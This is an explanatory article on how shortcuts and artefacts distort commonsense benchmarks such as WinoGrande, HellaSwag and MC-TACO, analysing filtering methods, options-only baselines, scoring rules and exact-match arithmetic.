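Pair scoring lowered RoBERTa's results by 10 points on WSC and 13 on WinoGrande, but the drop alone is not evidence of a shortcut, because random errors would also cause one. If RoBERTa's errors on WSC had been random, it would have got 0.897 × 0.897 = 80% of the pairs right, and it got 79%. On WinoGrande, the same calculation gives 51%, and it got 58%. Some pairs are probably harder than others, which raises the share of pairs with two right answers and could hide some reliance on association.

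The two scores together show how often a model's answer stayed the same when the word changed. Twins have opposite answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. The share of such pairs is twice the difference between the item score and the pair score. For RoBERTa on WinoGrande, it is 2 × (71.5 − 58.5) = 26%.

This calculation also helps interpret the claim in *Back to Square One* that popular language models perform randomly before they train on Winograd problems. The researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and checked which of the two special words the model preferred. For example, the choices for "the trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ..." were "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, all six models' pair scores were below the 25% expected from chance. The best model, a BERT variant called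 ALBERT, got 58.7% of items and 20.8% of pairs right, so it preferred the same word in both sentences of about 76% of pairs. A model would do this if it found "large" likelier than "small" almost everywhere, even if replacing "trophy" with "suitcase" made "small" much likelier. The low pair scores may therefore show a strong preference for common words rather than a complete lack of knowledge. On WSC, ALBERT got 57.6% of pairs right, well above chance, although the researchers discount that result because of WSC's artefacts.

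They also trained models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande. ALBERT's pair score on held-out WinoGrande items rose from 17% with no training to 53% with 2,000 examples, but only to 64% with 16,000. They argue that there are too many commonsense facts for a training set to cover. An example about steel may teach a model that steel is hard, but it will not teach it anything about styrofoam. They recommend using WinoGrande for testing, not training.

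*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies pair scoring, which it calls pairwise accuracy, to about 4,000 pairs of statements, one true and one false. For example, "To read books at night, one should turn on the lights" is true, but becomes false if "see stars" replaces "read books". The best model, UnifiedQA-3B, judged 71.3% of statements and 51.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% and 95.0% for people. Randomly scattered errors would again give almost the same pair score, 50.9%. BERT did slightly better than chance on single statements (51.8%) but got only 12.9% of pairs right, so it gave both statements the same verdict in about 78% of pairs. Singh and colleagues also showed another model both statements at once and asked which was true. Its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 70.6%, probably because it only had to find the more plausible of the two.

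### How WinoGrande filters out predictable items

WinoGrande's makers wanted to remove artefacts before anyone used the test. Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twins, each around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked the sentences and rejected those that were ambiguous or that they could solve from the words near the pronoun. About 53,000 sentences remained. Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied a filter called AFLite. It is a cheaper relative of an earlier method that filters machine-written wrong answers and retrains a model in every round. AFLite works as follows:

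1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the sentences, and discard those sentences.
2. Run the remaining 47,000 or so through this model and save its embedding of each one, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes from the text.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding. Each trains on its own random sample of 10,000 sentences and predicts the answers to the rest.
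4. Score each sentence by the share of these predictions that are right.
5. Delete the 500 sentences with the highest scores, provided that the scores are at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the sentences that are left. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500, or when too few remain to train on.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers will not have trained on a given sentence. If 43 of them predict its answer correctly, its score is 43/50 = 0.86, and it is a candidate for deletion. The idea is that a linear classifier is too simple to reason about the sentence, so if it can predict the answer, the embedding must contain some regularity that reveals it. In the end, 12,282 sentences remained.

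In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting", or in the twin, "dull". A model can solve both by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey loves and the negative word with the thing he ignores, and it would get full credit under paired scoring. Counting words wouldn't reveal this pattern either, because it depends on how the parts of the sentence relate rather than on any one word. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, a fuller study of AFLite, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) emphasise that the method can remove biases nobody has identified beforehand. However, AFLite doesn't distinguish artefacts from knowledge. People find things exciting when they love playing with them, and a person would probably answer the monkey question much as the classifiers do.

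RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 50.0% when it was given only the words around the blank that stands for the pronoun. The filter and the earlier checks therefore seem to have removed the simplest word associations.

However, RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when it also trained on the deleted sentences, which the researchers had released as extra training data. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered sentences, it did no better than chance. The smaller number of examples doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 examples from the full training data. It therefore learned something from the sentences AFLite had deleted as too predictable that worked on the filtered test. It may have learned the task itself, which may be easier to learn from easy examples, or a pattern that the filter had missed.

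The filter also broke up many pairs of twins by deleting only one sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of surviving sentences without a twin at about a third, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) puts it at slightly more than half. The development set, which researchers use while building a model, supports the higher figure, since Elazar and colleagues found twins for only 568 of its 1,267 sentences. Their RoBERTa model scored 78.3% on the whole set and 71.5% on the sentences with twins, which implies about 84% on the rest. They suspect that the sentences without twins contain artefacts, which the filter was meant to remove and which pair scoring can't check for in unpaired sentences.

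### The filter model's own weaknesses

A filter built on one model selects the items that are hard for that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the filter keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, A will score zero on the new test and B about 80%, although they are equally good. AFLite has the same bias to a lesser degree, because its classifiers are much weaker than a fully trained model.

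Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that using a model to filter test questions rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. A new model can top the ranking if its errors fall on questions the filter has deleted. The filter can also remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model is good at comparing sizes, for example, few questions about size will survive, and a later model that compares sizes badly will lose few marks.

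Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection by running a version of AFLite with 18 models on two NLI and two commonsense datasets. Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The models' ranking also depended on the filter. When the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

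Phang and colleagues did not include WinoGrande. WinoGrande's filter used RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's score of 79.1% may be somewhat too low compared with other models' scores. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since RoBERTa still beat BERT by 14 points.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these are hard, but others are ambiguous or mislabeled, and errors on those shouldn't count against a model. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues translated WinoGrande's 1,767 test sentences into Estonian for *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) and found that 89 of them (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. That could account for most of the 6% that people get wrong. Without a similar count for the sentences the filter deleted, it is unclear whether filtering raised the share of flawed items.

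### Paraphrases, translations and newer models

By 2021, a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, despite what Kocijan and colleagues describe as little progress in commonsense reasoning. That score means about 155 errors on the test set, and the 89 flawed items could account for more than half of them. WinoGrande therefore leaves little room to distinguish between strong models, and researchers have started changing its sentences instead.

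In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the same validation sentences that Elazar and colleagues used, so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ...". All ten models they tested, released between 2022 and 2024, did worse on the paraphrases. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 74% to 68%. On sentences that require knowledge about time, the Llama model fell less, from 79% to 74%.

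Gevers and colleagues found little evidence for their first suspicion, that the models had memorised the original sentences. None of the validation sentences appeared in the training data of Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. Pythia's accuracy on the originals still rose from 54% for the smallest model to 63% for the largest, while its accuracy on the paraphrases stayed at 52% or 53%. The training data of the first Llama models contained 22 of the sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those.

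The researchers suggest that the models rely on artefacts, but the paraphrases changed the scoring as well as the wording. For the original sentences, the program puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities the model gives the words that come after it, such as "is too large". For the paraphrases, no words follow the blank, so the program compares the probabilities of the options themselves, which depend partly on how common each option is. A model that generally gives "suitcase" a higher probability than "trophy" could choose it for both twins. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the new scoring might explain the drop, and they consider it the better measure. Separating the two explanations would require scoring both versions the same way.

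They also describe a more direct test of word association. In 2024, Han and colleagues replaced the options in Winograd schemas with ones more strongly associated with the wrong answer, and the models' scores fell.

Translation can easily add an artefact to a test. In one WinoGrande sentence, a girl eats less beans than meat because one of the two made her full. A machine translation into Estonian used a singular verb, which fits "meat" but not "beans", so a model could find the answer from grammar alone. The human translators rewrote the sentence to remove the clue. Ojastu and colleagues tested open and commercial models, which scored slightly lower on the human translation than on the English original, and much lower on the machine translations, even though some of those sentences had become easier. Up to 15% of the sentences they compared had lost their original meaning in machine translation,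 which probably explains much of the drop.

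## Choosing the ending without the beginning in HellaSwag

AFLite, the filter behind WinoGrande, deletes whole questions, whereas the earlier method it is based on replaces only their wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced that earlier method along with a test of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. A model reads one caption and the first words of the next, then picks the rest from four endings. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

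The right ending comes from the original caption. For the wrong ones, the researchers trained a small language model on captions and had it write 1,023 different endings for each question. They chose among these by a procedure called adversarial filtering:

1. Give each question nine of its machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
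4. In the test part, find machine-written endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace up to two per question with others that it finds more convincing.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new random split. Stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

The classifier used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, how predictable its words were and which common words it contained. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any machine-written ending they liked best. People scored 88% on the finished test. The best models of the time scored below 60%, but BERT soon reached 86.7%.

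### Why the first filter failed

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT answered SWAG questions. They trained and tested it on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT could therefore answer most SWAG questions from the words in the endings, without the beginning or the word order.

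The main cause was the model that wrote the wrong endings. The researchers reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on SWAG's machine-written endings, but it fell below 30% on endings written by GPT, the language model that OpenAI released in 2018. The filter can only choose from the endings it is given, and SWAG's pool presumably held too few that BERT would mistake for human ones.

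HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. One question, from a video labelled "Shaving", begins with a bearded man who talks to the camera and makes faces. The right ending is that he "then holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In the wrong endings, he:

- "is then seen eating food on a ladder while still speaking";
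- wipes down somebody's face, which leads into another man playing another person's flute;
- switches off and shows himself "via the washer and dryer", scrubbing the floor.

The wrong endings are all more or less grammatical, but two of them change topic halfway through, and the third would be odd after any beginning. A reader who hadn't seen the beginning would probably still choose the ending with the razor. Length doesn't help here, since the right ending is the shortest.

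A generator has more chances to make mistakes in a longer ending. After filtering, BERT still picked the human ending on WikiHow about 35% of the time when endings were one sentence long, 40% at two sentences and 50% at three. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for WikiHow because they were easy for people to judge and hard for BERT.

Human checking partly undid the filter's effect. Filtering lowered BERT's score on the video questions to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the machine-written endings were sensible. The researchers replaced the endings that crowd workers found realistic. People then reached 94%, and BERT scored 51.7% on the finished video questions. Endings that people can reject also seem easier for a model to reject. Across the whole test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

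RoBERTa and ALBERT came out later in 2019. In *None the wiser?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues trained all three models on the endings alone. The last column shows results for the same models trained normally, on whole questions.

| Model | SWAG, endings only | HellaSwag, endings only | HellaSwag, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.1% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa | 79.1% | 70.5% | 81.3% |
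| ALBERT | 81.1% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filter used BERT and worked against it, but failed against RoBERTa and ALBERT, two related models that appeared within months. Kavumba and colleagues ask whether RoBERTa did so well because it is stronger than BERT or merely because it is different. They also looked for telltale words and found none, and a classifier that only counted words did no better than always giving the most common label. So ALBERT learned something from the endings other than a giveaway word such as the "not" in earlier datasets.

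BERT also matched words between beginnings and endings, which an options-only test can't detect. A WikiHow question about excuses for unfinished homework advises the reader to blame technology. The right ending says that most people, including the teacher, have had setbacks because of technological problems. BERT instead chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. Zellers and colleagues point out that this ending is incoherent but has more words related to technology.

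### Large models that never trained on the test

BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT learned from thousands of HellaSwag questions. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) tested models that had not trained on the benchmarks. The largest was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA (which offers two ways of doing a practical task) and Social IQa (which asks about people's feelings and motives). The table gives Gopher's accuracy.

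| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Whole question | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.8 points |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |

On HellaSwag, Gopher beat guessing by 54 points when given the whole question and by 32 when given only the endings, so the endings account for about 59% of its advantage. The share was 76% on PIQA, 18% on Social IQa and 4% on WinoGrande. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), found much the same on HellaSwag and PIQA with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on different text.

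Gopher could not have learned the patterns in HellaSwag's distractors during training, so its options-only score probably came from assigning higher probability to the human endings than to text that a much weaker model generated in 2018. The score rises with model size, from 25.8% for a model with 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher. Li and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at exploiting surface cues. But some of the rise may come from common sense, such as knowing that people rarely eat on ladders while talking to a camera, even if that isn't the skill of working out what follows from a beginning.

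They recommend looking at the gap between a model's scores with and without the beginning, instead of the raw score. This is sensible, but a high score without the beginning limits how large the gap can be. Gopher answers 57% of HellaSwag correctly from the endings alone, so the beginning can add at most 43 points. Even if a model understood every beginning perfectly, its gap would shrink as it got better at judging the endings alone.

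### How the scoring rule changes the result

The models in this study didn't name an option. The researchers calculated a score for each ending from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. There are several ways to do this, where *n* is the number of tokens:

total score = sum of log p(token)

average score = total score ÷ *n*

Suppose a model gives each of the five tokens in a short ending a probability of 0.2, and each of the ten tokens in a long ending 0.3. The short ending has the higher total log-probability (5 × ln 0.2 = −8.0, against 10 × ln 0.3 = −12.0), but the long ending has the higher average per token (−1.2, against −1.6). Totals favour short endings because every extra token lowers the sum, while averages tend to favour long endings because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict.

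Another rule, pointwise mutual information, compares each ending with itself:

score = log p(ending, given the beginning) − log p(ending alone)

Each ending is scored only by how much the beginning raises its probability, so sounding likely on its own doesn't improve its score. Li and colleagues advise researchers to use this rule, or to use averages and also report the options-only score.

The HellaSwag score of the model with seven billion parameters ranged from 50.8% with the worst combination of scoring rule and prompt format to 70.5% with the best. That 19.7-point difference is about as large as the 19 points the same model gains from reading the beginning at all. The range was 16.2 points on PIQA, 4.6 on Social IQa and 2.3 on WinoGrande. Two published HellaSwag scores are therefore hard to compare unless both teams scored the endings in the same way.

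Always choosing the longest ending does about as well as guessing, so length is not much of an artefact in HellaSwag. But length can still distort the score of a model that favours long endings. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues found in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) that Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

### Partial inputs in other benchmarks

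PIQA's result does not depend on the model or on how it learned. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on PIQA with and without the goal that each pair of solutions is meant to achieve. It scored 79.5% with the goals and 73.5% without, nearly the same as Gopher's 80.5% and 73.2%. The clue seems to be in the solutions. The researchers searched for single words that gave away the answer and found no strong ones, as in HellaSwag.

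They ran the same experiment on three other tests. Trained only on the options, RoBERTa scored 21.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, compared with 73.8% on whole questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 24.5%, which is chance level. A second model, which had also trained on a database of commonsense facts, reached 34.4% on the ARC options, so a poor options-only score from one model doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

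The fourth test was Niven and Kao's mirrored argument dataset, on which BERT had dropped to near chance. RoBERTa scored 83.1% on it, and 78.5% with the reason hidden. Branco and colleagues take the second score as a sign of shortcuts. But a person wouldn't need the reason either in their example, where the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the options are that other search engines do or do not redirect to Google. With the claim hidden, RoBERTa scored exactly 50%, as it should on mirrored items.

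### Which answers stay the same

Chizhov and colleagues ran ten models on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, with and without the beginnings, and compared individual answers instead of total scores. Eight of the models had between one and two billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that the beginning plays no decisive role in those cases. Replacing the beginning with Latin filler text gave similar results for the small models.

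That doesn't follow, because the same ending can be the best choice both on its own and as a continuation. When Qwen 2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, saw all the options and named one, it was right 92% of the time with the beginnings and 70% without them. If its two sets of answers were independent, it would still be right both times on 0.92 × 0.70 = 64% of the questions. The table compares this kind of estimate, which assumes that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong endings, with the actual results.

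| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the beginning | 62% | 92% |
| Right without it | 47% | 70% |
| Same answer, if unrelated | 36% | 65% |
| Same answer, actual | 69% | 70% |
| Same wrong answer, if unrelated | 7% | 1% |
| Same wrong answer, actual | 26% | 3% |

Qwen's 70% is barely more than chance would produce. For Llama, the repeated errors are much stronger evidence. On a quarter of the questions, it chose the same wrong ending with and without the beginning, so the ending's own likelihood probably determined its answer. Chizhov and colleagues also point out that memorised answers can't explain repeated errors.

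### Faulty questions and GoldenSwag

The same study had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, check every validation question for faults. It found that:

- 39.7% had a beginning with a grammatical error or typo;
- 21.1% had another ending as good as the one marked correct;
- 4.1% had no plausible ending at all;
- 3.7% had the wrong ending marked as correct.

Claude found bad grammar in 6.1% of the right endings, and in at least one of the three wrong endings in 39.4% of the questions. If the errors are independent, about 15% of wrong endings have bad grammar. Bad grammar is therefore a clue that an ending is wrong, but most questions have no wrong ending with bad grammar.

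These judgements all come from one model, Claude, and some look doubtful. Qwen chose the marked ending in 83% of the questions where Claude found no ending plausible. The researchers blame GPT for the bad grammar in the video questions, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings. Claude faulted the grammar of 95.7% of the beginnings, which are captions from an existing collection.

Chizhov and colleagues propose a filtered subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with the faults above, questions with bad grammar in a wrong ending, and many whose endings differed greatly in length. This left 2,601 questions. They then dropped 1,076 that at least seven of their ten models had answered without the beginning, which left 1,525, or 15% of the original set. Only 27 of these are video questions, and the rest come from WikiHow.

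Small models score below 25% on GoldenSwag without the beginnings. This doesn't prove that the endings no longer reveal the answer, because the researchers had just removed the questions that these same models could answer from the endings. A score below chance means that the ending a small model ranks highest is now wrong more often than a random pick would be, which is itself a pattern. Models that weren't used in the filtering would give a fairer test.

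### Making "none of the above" correct

Kavumba and colleagues tried to weaken the clues without deleting questions. Their method, AddNone, adds the option "none of the above" to every question. It then copies 90% of the questions and gives each copy a different beginning, so that none of the original options fits. A program picks the most similar beginning from elsewhere in the training data. In one example, the task is to explain why "The tree chased the cat" makes no sense, and the answer is that a tree cannot run. In the copy, a mouse chases the cat, the options stay the same, and "none of the above" becomes correct.

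The program can pick a bad replacement. In another example, "he types using a piano" replaces "she danced to the piano". One of the options, that a piano can produce beautiful sounds, arguably does explain why typing on one makes no sense. In HellaSwag, the razor ending could easily fit the beginning of another shaving video.

AddNone also leaves part of the clue in place. It has 90 copies for every 100 original questions, so the human ending is right in 100 of every 190 items and "none of the above" is right in the other 90. The machine-written endings are never right. A model that could always recognise the human ending by its style would score 53%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. The mirrored items in Balanced COPA are stricter because each option is right once and wrong once.

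The researchers trained models on the enlarged data and tested them on the original HellaSwag questions. They divided these into easy questions, which RoBERTa or ALBERT had answered from the endings alone, and 1,573 hard ones. ALBERT's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 29.8% to 41.3%, or to 37.0% when the training set was no larger than the original. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell from 95.7% to 92.8%. RoBERTa's accuracy on the hard questions barely changed, from 39.1% to 39.7%. AddNone therefore seems to have made ALBERT rely more on the beginnings, with little sign of a benefit for RoBERTa. With the beginnings hidden, ALBERT still scored 53.3% after AddNone training, down from 61.4%.

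### HellaSwag scores in 2026

HellaSwag can barely separate the strongest models now. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic reported 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, compared with 95.6% for people. If Claude's count of wrongly marked answers is about right, much of the remaining 5% may be errors in the test. Leading laboratories have since mostly stopped reporting HellaSwag scores when they announce flagship models.

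The benchmark has lasted longer among developers of small and open models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, included it in the first version of its public leaderboard, and Google still reported it for its Gemma 3 base models in 2025. Developers can test small models on HellaSwag without needing them to follow instructions, because a program only has to compare the probabilities the models assign to the endings. But small models' answers also depend most on how likely an ending sounds by itself, so a developer who uses HellaSwag to choose between two of them may pick the one that is better at rating endings without their beginnings.

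## MC-TACO and exact-match scoring

In HellaSwag, a model picks the best of four endings. In MC-TACO, the source of the question about graduating from Duke, it judges each candidate answer separately, so the benchmark also tests whether its judgments are consistent with each other. Exact match rewards this consistency by giving credit for a question only when the model judges every candidate answer correctly.

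### Writing the questions and candidates

The questions are about single sentences from MultiRC, an existing reading-comprehension dataset. Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps:

1. A crowd worker read a sentence and wrote a question about one of the five kinds of temporal commonsense, along with a correct answer. A word or phrase copied from the sentence must not be enough to answer it.
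2. Two more workers checked the question, and the researchers kept it only if both approved. Each of the two added one right and one wrong answer, which made three right answers and two wrong ones.
3. Software expanded these to as many as 20 candidates. It changed numbers and units by rule, for example turning "1 day" into "10 days" or "once a week" into "twice a month". If there were still too few, it hid one word at a time and let BERT suggest replacements. For answers that described events, it searched a pool of 60,000 event phrases for similar ones.
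4. Four workers labelled each candidate as likely, unlikely or invalid. The researchers kept it only if all four chose "likely" or all four chose "unlikely".

MC-TACO has 13,225 question-answer pairs for 1,893 questions, or about seven candidate answers per question. The average ranges from 3.1 for stationarity to 9.4 for duration. About 30% of the data is for development, which includes fine-tuning, and the rest is for testing. Zhou and colleagues kept the development part small because they wanted models to rely on world knowledge they already had. BERT's score stopped improving after about 2,500 pairs, which they take as support for this approach. However, a model could also learn a few simple patterns from that many examples.

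Requiring all four workers to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline answers, which would best test whether a model knows how long something takes. Some of the remaining candidates are absurd. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) reprints a question about how often it rains in the summer, with "333.33 times" among the candidates. A model could probably reject that answer without reading the question. Exact match can't show how many candidates can be rejected this way, but an options-only test would.

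### Scoring one question by hand

In one MC-TACO item, Gerald Ratner, chairman of the company Ratners, says that a deal remains of "substantial benefit" to the company. The question is how long he spoke. "30 minutes" and "1 hour" are labeled likely, and "9 hours" and "twenty seconds" unlikely. BERT wrongly accepted "9 hours" but judged the other three answers correctly.

Let *f*(*a*, *q*) be 1 if a model labels candidate *a* of question *q* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Exact match multiplies these values within each question and averages the products over all the questions:

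EM = (sum over questions of [*f*(*a*₁, *q*) × *f*(*a*₂, *q*) × ...]) ÷ number of questions

For the chairman question, the product is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so BERT gets no credit. It would also score zero if it got all four candidates wrong.

F1 combines two fractions, precision and recall:

precision = likely candidates accepted ÷ all candidates accepted

recall = likely candidates accepted ÷ all likely candidates

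F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BERT accepted three candidates, two of which were likely, so its precision is 2/3. It missed no likely candidate, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. The benchmark's F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each question.

### The 2019 results

The table shows the scores Zhou and colleagues reported. ESIM is an older kind of neural network, tested here with two sets of pretrained word representations, GloVe and ELMo. Unit normalisation converts each time expression to its most natural unit before it is given to BERT, so "30 months" becomes "2.5 years".

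| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.2 | 8.1 |
| Always "likely" | 49.8 | 12.1 |
| Always "unlikely" | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| ESIM with GloVe | 50.3 | 20.9 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 54.9 | 26.4 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT with unit normalisation | 69.9 | 42.7 |
| Human | 87.1 | 75.8 |

A system that rejects every candidate answer gets exact-match credit only on questions with no likely answer, so 17.4% of the test questions must have none. By the same reasoning, 12.1% have only likely answers. A model can therefore get full credit on almost 30% of the questions by giving every candidate the same label. Workers supplied both right and wrong answers for every question, so the rule that four people must agree presumably removed all the candidates of one kind from these questions.

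The human score of 75.8 comes from one expert, who answered 100 questions and saw one candidate answer at a time. With so few questions, the margin of error is about eight points either way. BERT with unit normalisation scored 45 on the same questions, so the expert was clearly better, but the human score is a rough estimate of one person's performance and not a human ceiling.

### Errors that multiply

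The expert leads BERT with unit normalisation by 17 points on F1 and by 33 points on exact match. Wenzel and Jatowt emphasise that models lose much more than people do under stricter measures. Zhou and colleagues note that the expert drops by only 11 points from F1 to exact match, while the trained systems drop by almost 30. They suggest this may be further evidence that the systems associate surface forms, judging each candidate answer by its wording instead of using a single estimate of how long the event takes. Such a system might, for example, accept "1.5 months" but reject "6 weeks".

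As with the paired scores for Winograd schemas, however, random errors would produce the same pattern. Suppose that every question has seven candidates and that a model labels each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

EM ≈ *p*⁷

BERT's exact-match score of 42.7% corresponds to a per-candidate accuracy *p* of about 88.6%, and the expert's 75.8% corresponds to about 96.1%. A 7.5-point difference on single candidates thus produces a 33-point difference on whole questions.

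The drop from F1 to exact match follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose three of the seven candidates are likely, four are unlikely, and errors are scattered at random. A model that gets 88.6% of candidates right would have an F1 of about 87 and an exact match of 43, a drop of 44 points. A person who gets 96.1% right would have an F1 of about 95 and an exact match of 76, a drop of about 20. The model's drop is roughly twice the person's, although neither uses a shortcut. The real drops were 27 and 11 points, about the same ratio.

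Unit normalisation tests the "6 weeks" explanation more directly. It raised exact match by only three points, and the gain should have been much larger if BERT's main problem had been judging the same length of time differently in different units. BERT's mistake on the chairman question also has nothing to do with units, since "1 hour" and "9 hours" use the same one.

### Checking the estimate against real answers

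The seventh-power estimate is far too low for random guessing, which scored 8.1% rather than 0.8% (half to the seventh power). Random guesses are independent, so the difference must come from variation in the number of candidate answers per question, which ranges from 1 to 19. A guesser will often get full credit on questions with only one or two candidates.

Real errors aren't independent either. For example, a model that misreads a sentence may get several candidate answers to the same question wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer questions and raises exact match.

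Kim and Hwang's results make it possible to measure the combined effect. They showed models one candidate at a time and reported the percentage of candidates labelled correctly and the percentage of questions with at least one error. Subtracting the second percentage from 100 gives exact match. The table compares exact match with the seventh-power estimate. Meta's Llama 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o models came out in 2024.

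| Model | Candidates right | Exact match, estimated | Exact match, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 77.7% | 17% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 85.2% | 33% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.0% | 15% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 20% | 39.5% |

The smallest Llama model ran on the full test set, and the others ran on samples. In all four cases, raising the share of candidates labelled correctly to the seventh power gives far too low an estimate of the exact-match score. A power of about four fits much better. If it also holds for the 2019 results, BERT labelled about 81% of candidates correctly and the expert about 93%. The BERT figure seems plausible, since the smallest Llama model has nearly the same exact-match score and labelled 78% of candidates correctly.

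The correction weakens the arithmetical explanation but doesn't overturn it. A 12-point gap on single candidates still becomes a 33-point gap on whole questions, so the wider gap alone is not evidence that BERT was matching surface forms.

Kim and Hwang's results also give a good reason to use exact match, which can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy or F1. When they had the smaller Llama model review and revise its own answers, its accuracy (the share of candidates it got right) barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.4%, and its F1 went from 69.4 to 69.7. But its exact match fell from 40.2% to 23.6%, because the revisions spread about the same number of errors over many more questions.

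### Comparisons that would isolate a shortcut

Exact match therefore depends on both how many errors a model makes and how they are distributed across questions. One way to separate the two is to randomly shuffle the model's right and wrong marks among questions with the same number of candidates, then recalculate exact match. The more the real score exceeds the shuffled one, the more the errors are concentrated in the same questions. Doing the same calculation for people who make about as many errors as the model would show whether its verdicts are unusually incoherent for its accuracy. The 2019 comparison can't show this, because the expert made far fewer errors than the model.

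Researchers could also count how often a model labels two candidates differently when they mean the same thing, such as "1.5 months" and "6 weeks". A model that is right on 81% of candidates, with independent errors, would label 2 × 0.81 × 0.19 = 31% of such pairs inconsistently. A model that converts both answers to the same length of time before labeling them would never label them differently. A rate near 31% would be strong evidence that the model labels each wording separately, but it wouldn't identify the rule the model follows.

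Similarly, a model that accepts "30 minutes" and "1 hour" for the chairman should also accept "45 minutes". MC-TACO's scoring does not check for this consistency, because it treats durations as unrelated labels rather than points on an ordered scale.

None of these tests would detect a shortcut that produces consistent verdicts, such as accepting any duration from one minute to two hours for a speech, whatever the occasion. Detecting such a shortcut requires a contrast set.

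### Disputed labels and sudden jumps

Exact match is also very sensitive to labeling errors. If 2% of the labels are wrong and they are scattered over questions with seven candidates each, a model that judges every candidate correctly will agree with 98% of the labels but score only 0.98⁷ ≈ 87% on exact match.

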